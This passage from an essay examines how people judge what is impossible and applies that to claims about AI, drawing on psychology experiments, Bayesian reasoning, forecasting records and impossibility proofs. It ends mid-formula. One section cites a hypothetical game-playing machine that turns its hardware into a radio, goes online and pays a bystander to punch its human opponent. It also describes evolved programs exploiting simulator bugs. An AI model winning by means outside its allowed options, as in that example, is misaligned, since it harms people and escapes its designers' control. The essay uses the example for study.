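*Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events* (Goulding and Friedman, 2021) tested this idea with a list of 80 events, from wearing a baseball cap to living for a thousand years. A group of 56 American adults rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each event could ever happen in real life. Another 64 rated whether they had heard of each event, or a similar one, happening. The events' average ratings for possibility and similarity had a correlation of $r = 0.92$, where 1 would mean that all the averages lay on a straight line.

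Much of that is unsurprising, because almost any theory predicts that people will know of nothing like an impossible event and will think familiar events possible. Goulding and Friedman therefore removed every event for which the most common answer was either that it definitely could not happen or that something similar definitely had happened. For the remaining 18 events, the correlation was still substantial at 0.61, but if we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.84.

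In 2023 the same two psychologists reported six more experiments with 1,472 adults. They had fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before collecting the data. Again, how similar a future event seemed to known events strongly predicted whether people believed it was possible.

None of these correlations proves that similarity causes the belief. In the 80-event study, different people gave the two sets of ratings, so nobody adjusted one answer to fit the other, but something else could influence both. For instance, years of news stories about future surgery might make a brain transplant seem both more familiar and more possible.

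If adults do judge possibility by similarity, this is often sensible, because events that resemble real ones in the right respects usually can happen. It goes wrong when the events differ in a respect that determines whether they are possible. Goulding and Friedman suggest that people may think a brain transplant possible because it is like a heart transplant. A donor heart can beat without its old nerves, but a donor brain would be of little use unless surgeons could join it to the patient's spinal cord, so judging by similarity makes people too optimistic in this case.

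What people conclude about AI depends on what they compare it with. Someone who thinks of a language model as a bigger version of a phone's autocomplete will find it absurd that one could disprove a famous conjecture. People who compare it to a brilliant student won't be surprised, but they may wrongly assume that it remembers yesterday's conversation. We can't tell which comparison to use from how similar the model feels to either one.

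Goulding and colleagues also describe a way of judging possibility that would lead people to believe too much. Adults may look for something that would prevent an event, such as a law of physics, rather than for a way it could happen, and call the event possible if they find nothing. The less physics a person knows, the fewer obstacles she will find. She could then accept a prediction that AI will cure every disease because nothing relevant came to mind, which is much the same reason a four-year-old rejects onion juice as impossible.

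### When "can't" means "mustn't"

Younger children often say that nobody could wear pyjamas to school or falsely tell a parent that school is closed. These denials have little to do with missing causes or precedents, since young children lie themselves and so know that people lie and how they do it. Psychologists who favour a *normative* account think that children do not fully separate what can happen from what should happen.

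Adults show traces of this too. They normally agree that immoral acts are possible, but Goulding and colleagues report that adults who have to answer quickly are more likely to call such acts impossible. Time pressure has no such effect on their answers about ordinary or improbable events. But Pabla and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults called immoral acts impossible more than 25% of the time even when asked to deliberate. They suspect that these adults thought the question was about what is permissible, as when people say "You can't park here".

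Children deny more firmly that harmless oddities are possible than that wrongdoing is, which counts against the normative account as a full explanation. If they said "impossible" because they disapproved, the pattern should be reversed. Goulding and colleagues suggest combining the accounts. Children may start by calling anything they do not expect "impossible", whether it breaks a law of nature or a rule of good behaviour. Knowledge of precedents would then explain why they accept that planes can be polka-dotted before they accept that alligators can be under beds, and knowledge of causes would help them change their minds when someone prompts them to reflect.

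People use "can't" in both senses when they talk about AI. "A machine can't decide who goes to prison" might mean that no machine could judge a case well, or that no country should let one try. A test of how well an AI system judges cases is relevant to the first claim but may be irrelevant to the second. Disapproving of machine judges might also lead people to doubt that a machine could do the job, but this is a guess, because the experiments were about human wrongdoing. Goulding and colleagues cite one finding in its favour, that adults who think more extraordinary actions permissible also tend to think more extraordinary achievements possible, such as teleporting an object to a distant place.

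People can correct a mistaken first reaction if they stop to check it. Children who do well on trick questions such as "What do cows drink?", where the first answer that comes to mind is "milk", are also better at telling improbable events from impossible ones. Samuel Ronfard and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people check a first reaction only when they feel unsure of it. But Goulding and colleagues point out that a child who knows nothing about how an event could happen may feel quite certain that it couldn't, and so never check. The same may be true of an adult who knows little about AI, so her confidence doesn't show that she has thought about it.

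### Traits that people think of as human

Many judgements about AI concern abilities that people value in themselves, and unfamiliarity probably only partly explains these judgements. In 2018 the psychologists Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo studied which features of the human mind people think science could fully explain. Participants were most doubtful about traits that we know by introspection, such as feeling empathy, and traits that seem to make humans exceptional, such as appreciating music. They were less doubtful about reaching for objects or forgetting things. The complexity of a trait made no significant difference, so their doubts don't seem to have come just from thinking that some parts of the mind are too complicated for science.

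Someone can doubt that science can explain a trait without doubting that a machine could have it, or could do the work that people use it for. Engineers train language models without first explaining the abilities that result. But many people connect inner experience with practical ability. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it is that AI systems will *never* have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers.

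The two groups differed more sharply over which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI system could not match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books without it. No more than half of the researchers thought this about any task on the list. Someone who doubts that machines can feel and believes that therapy requires feeling will conclude that no machine could be a good therapist. Dreksler and colleagues measured opinions, so their results don't show which group is right. Comparing how patients fare with human and AI therapists would test whether AI can match humans at therapy.

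News about AI may also change which traits people regard as essential. In 2023 Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported five studies, with 5,111 people, in which participants rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human after reading about advances in AI. If people keep redefining what is essentially human as whatever machines still lack, then "AI will never have what makes us human" will stay true whatever machines achieve, so it can't be used to predict what they will achieve. Changing one's mind in this way can still be reasonable, since someone who thought that only humans could play chess well, and learns that a machine can too, has reason to look elsewhere for what sets people apart. Santoro and Monin also asked participants about what is essential to humans, not about what AI will be able to do.

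### How well people predict what AI systems do

Unlike the studies described so far, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tests whether people's expectations of AI are accurate. In a laboratory experiment, participants were given economic problems about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing with others and playing strategic games. They made their own choices and then predicted what an AI system would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's actual choice. Individuals' predictions also closely followed their own choices, so people seem to have based their predictions on what they would do themselves.

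People make a similar mistake about difficulty. According to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), an AI system may pass an exam that most people would fail, then fail a spelling test that almost anyone would pass. ChatGPT passed a business-school course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Raphaël Raux, a co-author of the paper, told Zaino in *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people project human ideas of difficulty onto AI. As a result, they overreact when it succeeds at something hard or fails at something easy.

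This kind of reasoning could produce confident errors in either direction. A person who sees an AI system miscount letters may conclude that it could never do serious mathematics, because a human who couldn't count couldn't do it either. Someone who sees it pass a hard exam may trust it not to make a silly mistake in their accounts. Both assume that abilities that go together in people also go together in AI, which may not be true. In the experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected the different abilities of AI agents to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate how well the agents would do compared with themselves, so it would be wrong to assume that people generally underestimate AI.

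One experiment did not find the overreaction. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports on 577 people who could use AI to generate diagrams. The researchers had planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised the researchers. The effect may depend on the task, since generating diagrams differs from answering a parent's questions, as the chatbot in Raux's research did.

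Reading an AI system's account of its reasoning does not seem to correct people's picture of how it works. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether 80 people could work out from such texts how one step had influenced another, and compared their 4,000 answers with the steps' actual influence on each other in the model. No participant got more than half of their answers right. Neither a background in science or technology nor frequent use of AI helped.

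People can even misjudge their own use of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people use AI more often than they say they would, and overestimate how much it helps with simple tasks. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task.

These experiments measure how well people understand or predict existing systems. They do not track whether feats that people judge impossible for AI later occur, so they cannot show how often such judgements are wrong. They do give a reason to distrust a judgement of this kind when it rests on how a human with the same strengths and weaknesses would perform.

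### Yudkowsky's absurdity heuristic

These studies suggest a rule of thumb that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, named the *absurdity heuristic* in 2007. People who use it judge things that are very unlike what they know to be false or impossible. His examples of what triggers it include an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upwards and machines thinking. He thought the heuristic useful for detecting nonsense, and it correctly rules out the first two examples, but he described three conditions under which it misleads.

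1. *The person knows an underlying law that should override appearances.* Almost everything we let go of falls, so an object that falls upwards sounds absurd. Someone who understands why things fall can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and she should trust the calculation.
2. *The person has other evidence, perhaps only statistical, and ignores it because the conclusion sounds silly.* Yudkowsky's example was research suggesting that extra spending on medicine brings no overall benefit to health. Many people dismiss this because medicine obviously cures the sick. The research is open to dispute, but its critics need to find fault with the studies, and the oddness of the result is not a fault.
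3. *The familiar pattern does not stay stable over the period in question.* What counts as normal changes a great deal in fifty years, so a person who rules out whatever would look strange today will rule out much of what happens.

The third condition fits Turing's complaint that people judged all machines by the small, single-purpose ones they had seen. Yudkowsky went further and claimed that, over the last few centuries, people who called ideas about the future absurd would have predicted it better by admitting they did not know.

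He did not conclude that anything can happen. He pointed out that, as far as we know, none of the twentieth-century events that would have astonished people in the nineteenth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. On this view, predictions that AI systems will run companies and that they will design a perpetual motion machine may sound equally strange, but only the second conflicts with a well-tested law.

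### What Sagan and Alexander object

People defending a strange idea often tell stories about inventors who were mocked. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". The stories show that some true ideas sounded absurd, but to judge the next absurd-sounding idea, we also need to know how many false ideas sounded absurd.

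Suppose that, of 1,000 new ideas, 50 are true and 950 are false, and that 40% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones sound absurd. Then 20 true ideas and 760 false ones sound absurd, so an absurd-sounding idea has about a 2.6% chance of being true, compared with 5% for an idea picked at random. With these invented figures, sounding absurd roughly halves the chance that an idea is true, which is not nearly enough to justify calling it impossible.

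In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander raised a deeper objection. He had made fun of a plan for an enormously long skyscraper in the Saudi desert, and a reader asked whether he was relying on the absurdity heuristic. Alexander answered that every argument has to rely on it somewhere. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that Saudi builders cannot work ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could research Saudi building costs to support that, but he would then be assuming that the Saudis have no amazing secret construction technology. At some point he has to dismiss a possibility because it is too silly to investigate.

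Alexander is right that nobody can argue for every premise, and Spencer said much the same about proofs, but it matters which premises a person leaves undefended. The assumption about Saudi builders rests on a long and fairly stable record, because people have put up many buildings and builders' costs rarely differ tenfold for the same work. Someone who says it is absurd to think an AI system will ever run a company is assuming, as Turing's critics did, that future machines will share the limits of present ones. That assumption rests on a short record, and the systems have changed a good deal over the period it covers.

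## How much a failed search or a confident argument can rule out

Some people call a thing impossible because they spent an afternoon, or a career, looking for a way it could happen and found none. Others have an argument that it cannot happen. Both have better grounds than someone who just finds the idea absurd, and probability theory helps to show how much better.

### Weighing "I looked and found no way"

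Suppose an engineer wants to know whether there is any way to do a certain task, and thinks it equally likely that there is and that there isn't. She searches and finds nothing. Let $s$ be the chance that her search would have succeeded if a way existed. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a way exists is now

$$P(\text{a way exists}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{0.5\,(1-s)}{0.5\,(1-s)+0.5}=\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

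If her search would have found an existing way 30% of the time, the probability that one exists falls only from 50% to about 41%, so she has learned little. If it would have found one 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. She could say "I looked and found no way" in either case, so her listeners need to ask how good the search was.

Even the better search leaves her well short of certainty. To get from even odds to one in a million, she would need a search that missed an existing way only about once in a million times. The result also depends on her starting odds. If she had started out 90% confident that a way existed, failing with the search that finds an existing way 95% of the time would leave her at 31%.

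Extra searchers help if they look in different places. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a way exists, and ten people search for it independently, each with a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If all ten fail, the chance that it exists falls to about 3%. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. If there is a one-in-five chance that an existing way lies somewhere none of them would think to look, their failure cannot lower the chance that it exists below about 17%, however many of them search.

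The engineer will find it hard to estimate $s$, because she judges her thoroughness by her own idea of where a solution might be. If that idea has a gap, she won't search there or notice that she hasn't. Her record on other problems is a better guide. Colleagues could give her tasks that they already know how to do, without telling her how, and count how many she works out.

### Ciphers that their designers cannot break

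A designer who says that nobody can break his cipher is making an impossibility judgement, and often his only evidence is that he tried to break it and failed. Babbage remarked in 1864 that people with even a moderate knowledge of codes were convinced they could make one that nobody else could decipher. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier later wrote that anyone, expert or beginner, can "create an algorithm that he himself can't break". In *Schneier's Law*, he objects to designers treating their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is secure.

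That failure is weak evidence because $s$ is very low for the designer. If he had known the idea that breaks the cipher, he would have used it to improve the design. Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, recalled that as a student in the early 1970s he invented a scheme he thought would defeat even government intelligence agencies. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where students had to break it for homework.

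Schneier advises asking anyone who vouches for a security system which systems they have broken. A good answer shows that the person can find weaknesses when they exist, which is evidence that $s$ is high. For the cipher itself, he trusts only years of analysis by the best cryptographers.

A single expert review that finds no flaw is weak evidence that none exists. Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke it again in two days. Schneier adds that a competent analyst can break most amateur ciphers after a short review, but that usually nobody looks again at the ones that survive. Any weakness in a surviving cipher is one that a short review missed, so another short review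 may well miss it too.

Some of these weak designs end up in use. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, describes researchers' attacks on a home-made method of authenticating messages in a protocol for electricity grids. The basic attack recovered the secret key with 13 queries. A refined version needed four queries and about 34 million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly.

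A failed search can be good evidence. If many skilled people who have broken other ciphers attack a cipher for years with different methods and fail, that is good evidence that it is hard to break. It is stronger evidence than the designer's own failure to break it, because the experts would probably have found a way if there were one.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

A search can also fail because the searcher has added a condition to the task without noticing. Researchers who work on digital evolution have collected examples of this. They write a program that makes many candidate designs, scores each one, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The program contains no assumptions about how a design should look, so it can produce designs that the researchers never considered.

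*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary programs surprising the researchers who ran them. In one, a team led by Antoine Cully wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. They classified ways of walking by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and used a simulator to search for the fastest one for every combination. One combination had all six feet touching the ground 0% of the time, which the team thought was impossible. The program found a way for the robot to do it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The team was right that the robot could not walk upright without using its feet, but the task did not require it to stay upright.

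Another group disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected that the arm could only push a small box around. Instead, the program made the arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then held the box firmly. The researchers were right that the gripper could not open itself, but they had not thought of using the box to open it.

In a third case, the researchers were wrong about their own software. Players of the video game NERO put up walls so that their evolving robots would learn to walk round them. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls, which should have been impossible. It worked because of a little-known bug in the game's physics simulator. The case shows that a person can reason correctly from the rules as she understands them and still be wrong about what a program will do, because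 the program follows the rules actually in its code. It is not evidence about whether real robots can climb walls.

Professional designers told the engineer Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. They asked how evolution could find the right structure among so many possibilities. Bentley's program did not have to examine them all, because it scored partial successes such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight, and built on the designs that did well. It produced several working tables, and people used one of them for nearly two decades. So when early results can guide a search, a large number of possibilities does not show that the search must fail.

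We can't use these stories to estimate how often researchers are wrong when they call something impossible. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as "greatest hits". Nobody submitted the many cases in which researchers thought something was impossible and no program ever did it. The collection is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once you know it, which makes a trick like walking on elbows seem obvious to anyone who has just read about it.

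### Closed domains and open ones

In some domains a person can check every option. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so players can fill them in at most $9!=362{,}880$ orders. A computer can quickly check every possible game and confirm that nobody can beat a player who makes no mistakes. For this search $s$ is 1, apart from the chance of an error in the program.

A complete check can even show that a good argument is wrong. Babak Hodjat, one of Lehman's co-authors, had an evolutionary program that produced a solution to a signal-routing problem. The solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so he suspected a scoring mistake and tested it on every possible case. It gave the right answer each time. The solution relied on the order in which the software applied the rules, which the experimenters had not counted as part of the solution when they judged it too short.

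Most questions about the real world don't allow a check like this. Yudkowsky uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for cases where people cannot think through all of an agent's options. This depends on the domain as well as the agent. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site to which he contributed, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the human can also play perfectly.

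The entry then points out that a machine playing the game is a physical object. In its example, the machine uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human. A related entry, *real is rich*, gives more ordinary options for a real game of chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing her with candy or switching the pieces when she isn't looking.

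None of this counts as winning under the rules, so it is still true that nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses by legal moves. But the check does not show that nothing could break the player's concentration or remove her from the game. People who have ruled out every option on a list therefore need to ask whether the list covers everything the system could do, or only what its designers meant it to do.

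Arbital notes that a program may be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that humans have difficulty handling. For example, the program that made the robot walk on its elbows had far less knowledge of robots than Cully's team did.

Cognitive uncontainability doesn't show that an option works just because nobody can list them all. *rich domain* partly allows for this in its definition of an open, or "rich", domain. The options must be too many and too irregular for us to search for the best strategies, and what we know about how the domain works must not give us firm limits on what can happen. Where we do know such a limit, we can rule out options that nobody has thought of.

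A chessboard puzzle shows how an argument can rule out more than a failed search. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed, leaving 62 squares, and the task is to cover these exactly with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. There are far too many arrangements to try by hand, but a short argument shows that none of them works. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour. But the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Unless it contains a mistake, this argument removes the doubt that a failed search would leave about the arrangements nobody tried.

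### When the argument itself may be wrong

Anyone can check the chessboard argument in a minute, but most arguments about what can happen in the world are longer and depend on assumptions that are harder to test. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe when experts give such an argument and conclude that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Let $X$ be the event that the catastrophe happens, and $A$ the claim that the experts' argument is sound. The experts have calculated the chance of $X$ on the assumption that they are right, which is $P(X\mid A)$. The overall chance is

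$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A).$$

Suppose the experts' figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. Then

$$P(X)\approx 10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}.$$

The probability of catastrophe is then one in a million, a thousand times the experts' estimate of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake, so if the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that their argument was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

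The formula also applies to claims that something is completely impossible. An argument for such a claim gives $P(X\mid A)=0$, but $P(X)$ can still be well above zero. For example, someone might have an argument that no AI will ever write a great novel, and be 90% sure that it is sound. If it isn't sound, she gives even odds that an AI will write one. Her overall probability that an AI will do so should then be $0.1\times0.5$, or 5%, which is too high for her to be nearly certain that none will.

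Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments fail. One study of a large biomedical database found that about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted, though it may differ between sciences.

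Ord and colleagues also suggest estimating three sources of error separately: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his *theory* was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo understood the physics, but their *model* left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a *calculation* error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

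Long arguments give more room for error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

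The case for the collider's safety did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so they would see the same evidence even if most planets had been destroyed.

### What if the argument fails?

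Ord and colleagues consider $P(X\mid\text{not-}A)$, the chance of the event if the argument is flawed, the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion false. For example, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument about the collider and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier estimate. Their correction depends on a complicated model of how planets form, so it could be wrong too.

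We can estimate the term by setting the argument aside and asking what the remaining evidence supports. If someone uses a faulty calculation to show that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, finding the fault gives us no reason to worry, because nobody knows of any mechanism by which a falling pencil could do that. Ord and colleagues add that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. By contrast, if someone's only reason for thinking a cipher secure is a proof, and the proof is faulty, we should judge the cipher by how often untested ciphers turn out to be weak.

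Further arguments can also lower the estimate if they don't depend on the same assumptions. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several reasons to think it wouldn't. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Even if they didn't, natural collisions would have created similar black holes, and any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

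But combining arguments does not justify every tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster. If three independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and there was a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if all three were flawed, the overall risk would be about $10^{-12}$, which is $10^{28}$ times as large as $10^{-40}$. To make $10^{-40}$ believable, someone would have to show that the physicists were almost incapable of error.

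Ord and colleagues sometimes ask how low the unknown term, the chance of disaster given a flaw, would have to be for a risk to be acceptable. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept a risk from the Geneva collider equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, when the world's population was about 6.5 billion. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that most flaws in such a report would be harmless slips, which would make the chance of disaster given a flaw much lower. This is a fair reply, but counting only serious flaws lowers $P(\text{not-}A)$ and raises $P(X\mid\text{not-}A)$, so both terms have to use the same meaning of "flawed".

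Extra uncertainty can often lower an event's estimated probability as easily as raise it, but when the argued probability is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it and a great deal above. Ord and colleagues accept that their formula also applies to their own paper. They suppose that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take experts' figures at face value. In their example, the overall probability would then be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the experts' figure.

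We can trust some very small probabilities. Lottery companies can rely on odds of millions to one without going bankrupt, because they know how the draw works and have seen many draws. No comparable record supports an argument that AI will never do something.

### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

Most people who say "impossible" have no retraction rate to consult, so the best available guide may be how often people are wrong when they feel just as sure. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people general-knowledge questions and asked for the odds that each answer was right. People who gave extreme odds were wrong much more often than those odds implied, yet they were willing to bet money on them. Other research from that period found that people were most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on quite easy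 ones.

Those questions already had answers that people could look up. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing experts on the future instead, and published the study as a book in 2005. A New York Times review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) gives the main figures. In the 2005 study, 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics made 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called sure things did not.

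The 15% figure does not exactly measure how often outcomes that experts thought impossible happened, because their rating scale was coarse. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. They could not express a chance of one in a million, and an expert who thought an outcome had a 3% chance would probably have rated it 0. If 0 covered everything below 5%, the outcomes rated 0 should have happened less than 5% of the time, so rounding cannot explain a figure of 15%. But if "little or no chance" also included outcomes rated 1, the experts' overconfidence was less serious than it looks.

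Many people have retold this study as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock used the joke himself, but says it applied to many, not all, of his questions. The experts did best on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

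Someone who says AI will "never" do a task is making a forecast about a very long period, and people often misjudge how small chances add up over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of an event with a 1% chance of happening each year. If the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. People who average the yearly chances instead will say 1%. In the same way, someone may think AI is very unlikely to do a certain task this year, think the same about every other year, and conclude that it will never happen. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. Decades without success would be some reason to think the chance was below 1% all along, just as failing to find a way to do something is some reason to think there isn't one.

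### Scoring "absurd" against "I don't know"

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky claims that "I don't know" would have served people better than "absurd". More precisely, he writes that the absurdity heuristic has "done worse than maximum entropy", which for a question with two possible answers means giving each 50%. One of his examples is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors he would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

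We can test the claim with the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and a confident mistake scores very low. A person who always says 50% scores $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$ whatever happens. The table shows how someone who dismisses an event would score, and how often dismissed events would have to happen for always saying 50% to score better on average.

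| Chance given to the dismissed event | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | "50%" does better if more than this share happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 | 27% |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −0.001 | 10% |
| One in a million | −13.82 | Almost 0 | 5% |
| Zero | Minus infinity | 0 | Any at all |

If people mean "1%" when they call an idea absurd, Yudkowsky is right only if more than about 15% of the ideas they dismissed came true. If they mean "one in a million", the threshold is 5%. If they mean zero, they do worse than someone who knows nothing as soon as one dismissed event occurs.

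A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's article defended him with a similar calculation. If people who call something absurd give it a 1% chance, and 10% of such things happen, then they lose much more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right, compared with people who say 10%. This is correct, but it compares them with people who know the true rate. The average log score is about −0.33 for saying 10%, −0.47 for saying 1% and −0.69 for saying 50%. So the dismissers, though overconfident, still do better than people who say 50% because they don't know.

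Someone who knows nothing probably shouldn't give every strange idea a 50% chance either. Suppose a hundred people each predict that a different inventor will build the first flying car. At most one of them can be right, so anyone who gave each prediction a 50% chance would contradict herself.

Yudkowsky's claim is about a rate, which can't be estimated from famous mistakes alone. Suppose a historian collects 20 notorious cases in which experts called something impossible and it then happened. If these come from 100 dismissals, the experts were wrong 20% of the time, which would support Yudkowsky even if by "impossible" they had meant a 1% chance. If they come from 2,000, the experts were wrong 1% of the time, and a 1% estimate was correct. The historian's list would be the same in both cases. Another reader also objected that things which looked absurd a century ago and have since happened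 are a highly selected sample. Clarke's collection is selected in the same way.

To measure how often such dismissals are wrong, someone would have to write down a large number of dismissed ideas before anyone knew the outcomes, and then wait. Each idea would need a deadline, because a claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right. Without deadlines, the count of mistakes could only go up.

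Tetlock's experts did record their forecasts in advance, and their figure of about 15% is almost exactly the rate at which saying 1% is no better than saying 50%. But most of their questions were about ordinary politics and economics. A government losing ground at the next election may be unlikely, but it doesn't sound absurd, and ideas that really do sound absurd may come true much less often.

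## Mathematical proofs that AI cannot do something

A theorem, like the argument about dominoes on a chessboard, seems to avoid the problems of failed searches and overconfident experts. Researchers have offered several theorems that seem to set equally firm limits on AI. People who rely on them usually argue in three steps:

1. *Theorem:* no system of kind S can do task T.
2. *Linking premise:* real AI systems are of kind S, and T is the task that people want them to do.
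3. *Conclusion:* real AI systems cannot do what people want.

Mathematicians check the theorem, but the premise linking it to AI is a claim about the world, and often nobody states it. That premise is usually the first place to look for a flaw in arguments of this form.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, mechanical system of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Critics of machine intelligence inferred that every machine has questions it cannot answer, and that the human mind is therefore superior to any machine. Alan Turing accepted the theorem but replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. He added that a person who answers a question that one machine cannot answer has outdone only that machine, since another might answer it.

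### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The most famous impossibility proof in AI concerns the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Its basic part is a linear threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

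A single unit cannot compute *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each pair of inputs puts a condition on the unit's weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$.

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | $0\le\theta$ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $w_1>\theta$ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $w_2>\theta$ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | $w_1+w_2\le\theta$ |

Both weights are greater than $\theta$, so their sum is greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, and therefore $w_1+w_2>\theta$. This contradicts the condition for the inputs 1, 1, so no choice of weights works and no amount of training can help.

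Three units in two layers can do it easily. Let

$$h_1=1\text{ if }x_1+x_2>0.5,\qquad h_2=1\text{ if }x_1+x_2>1.5,\qquad y=1\text{ if }h_1-h_2>0.5,$$

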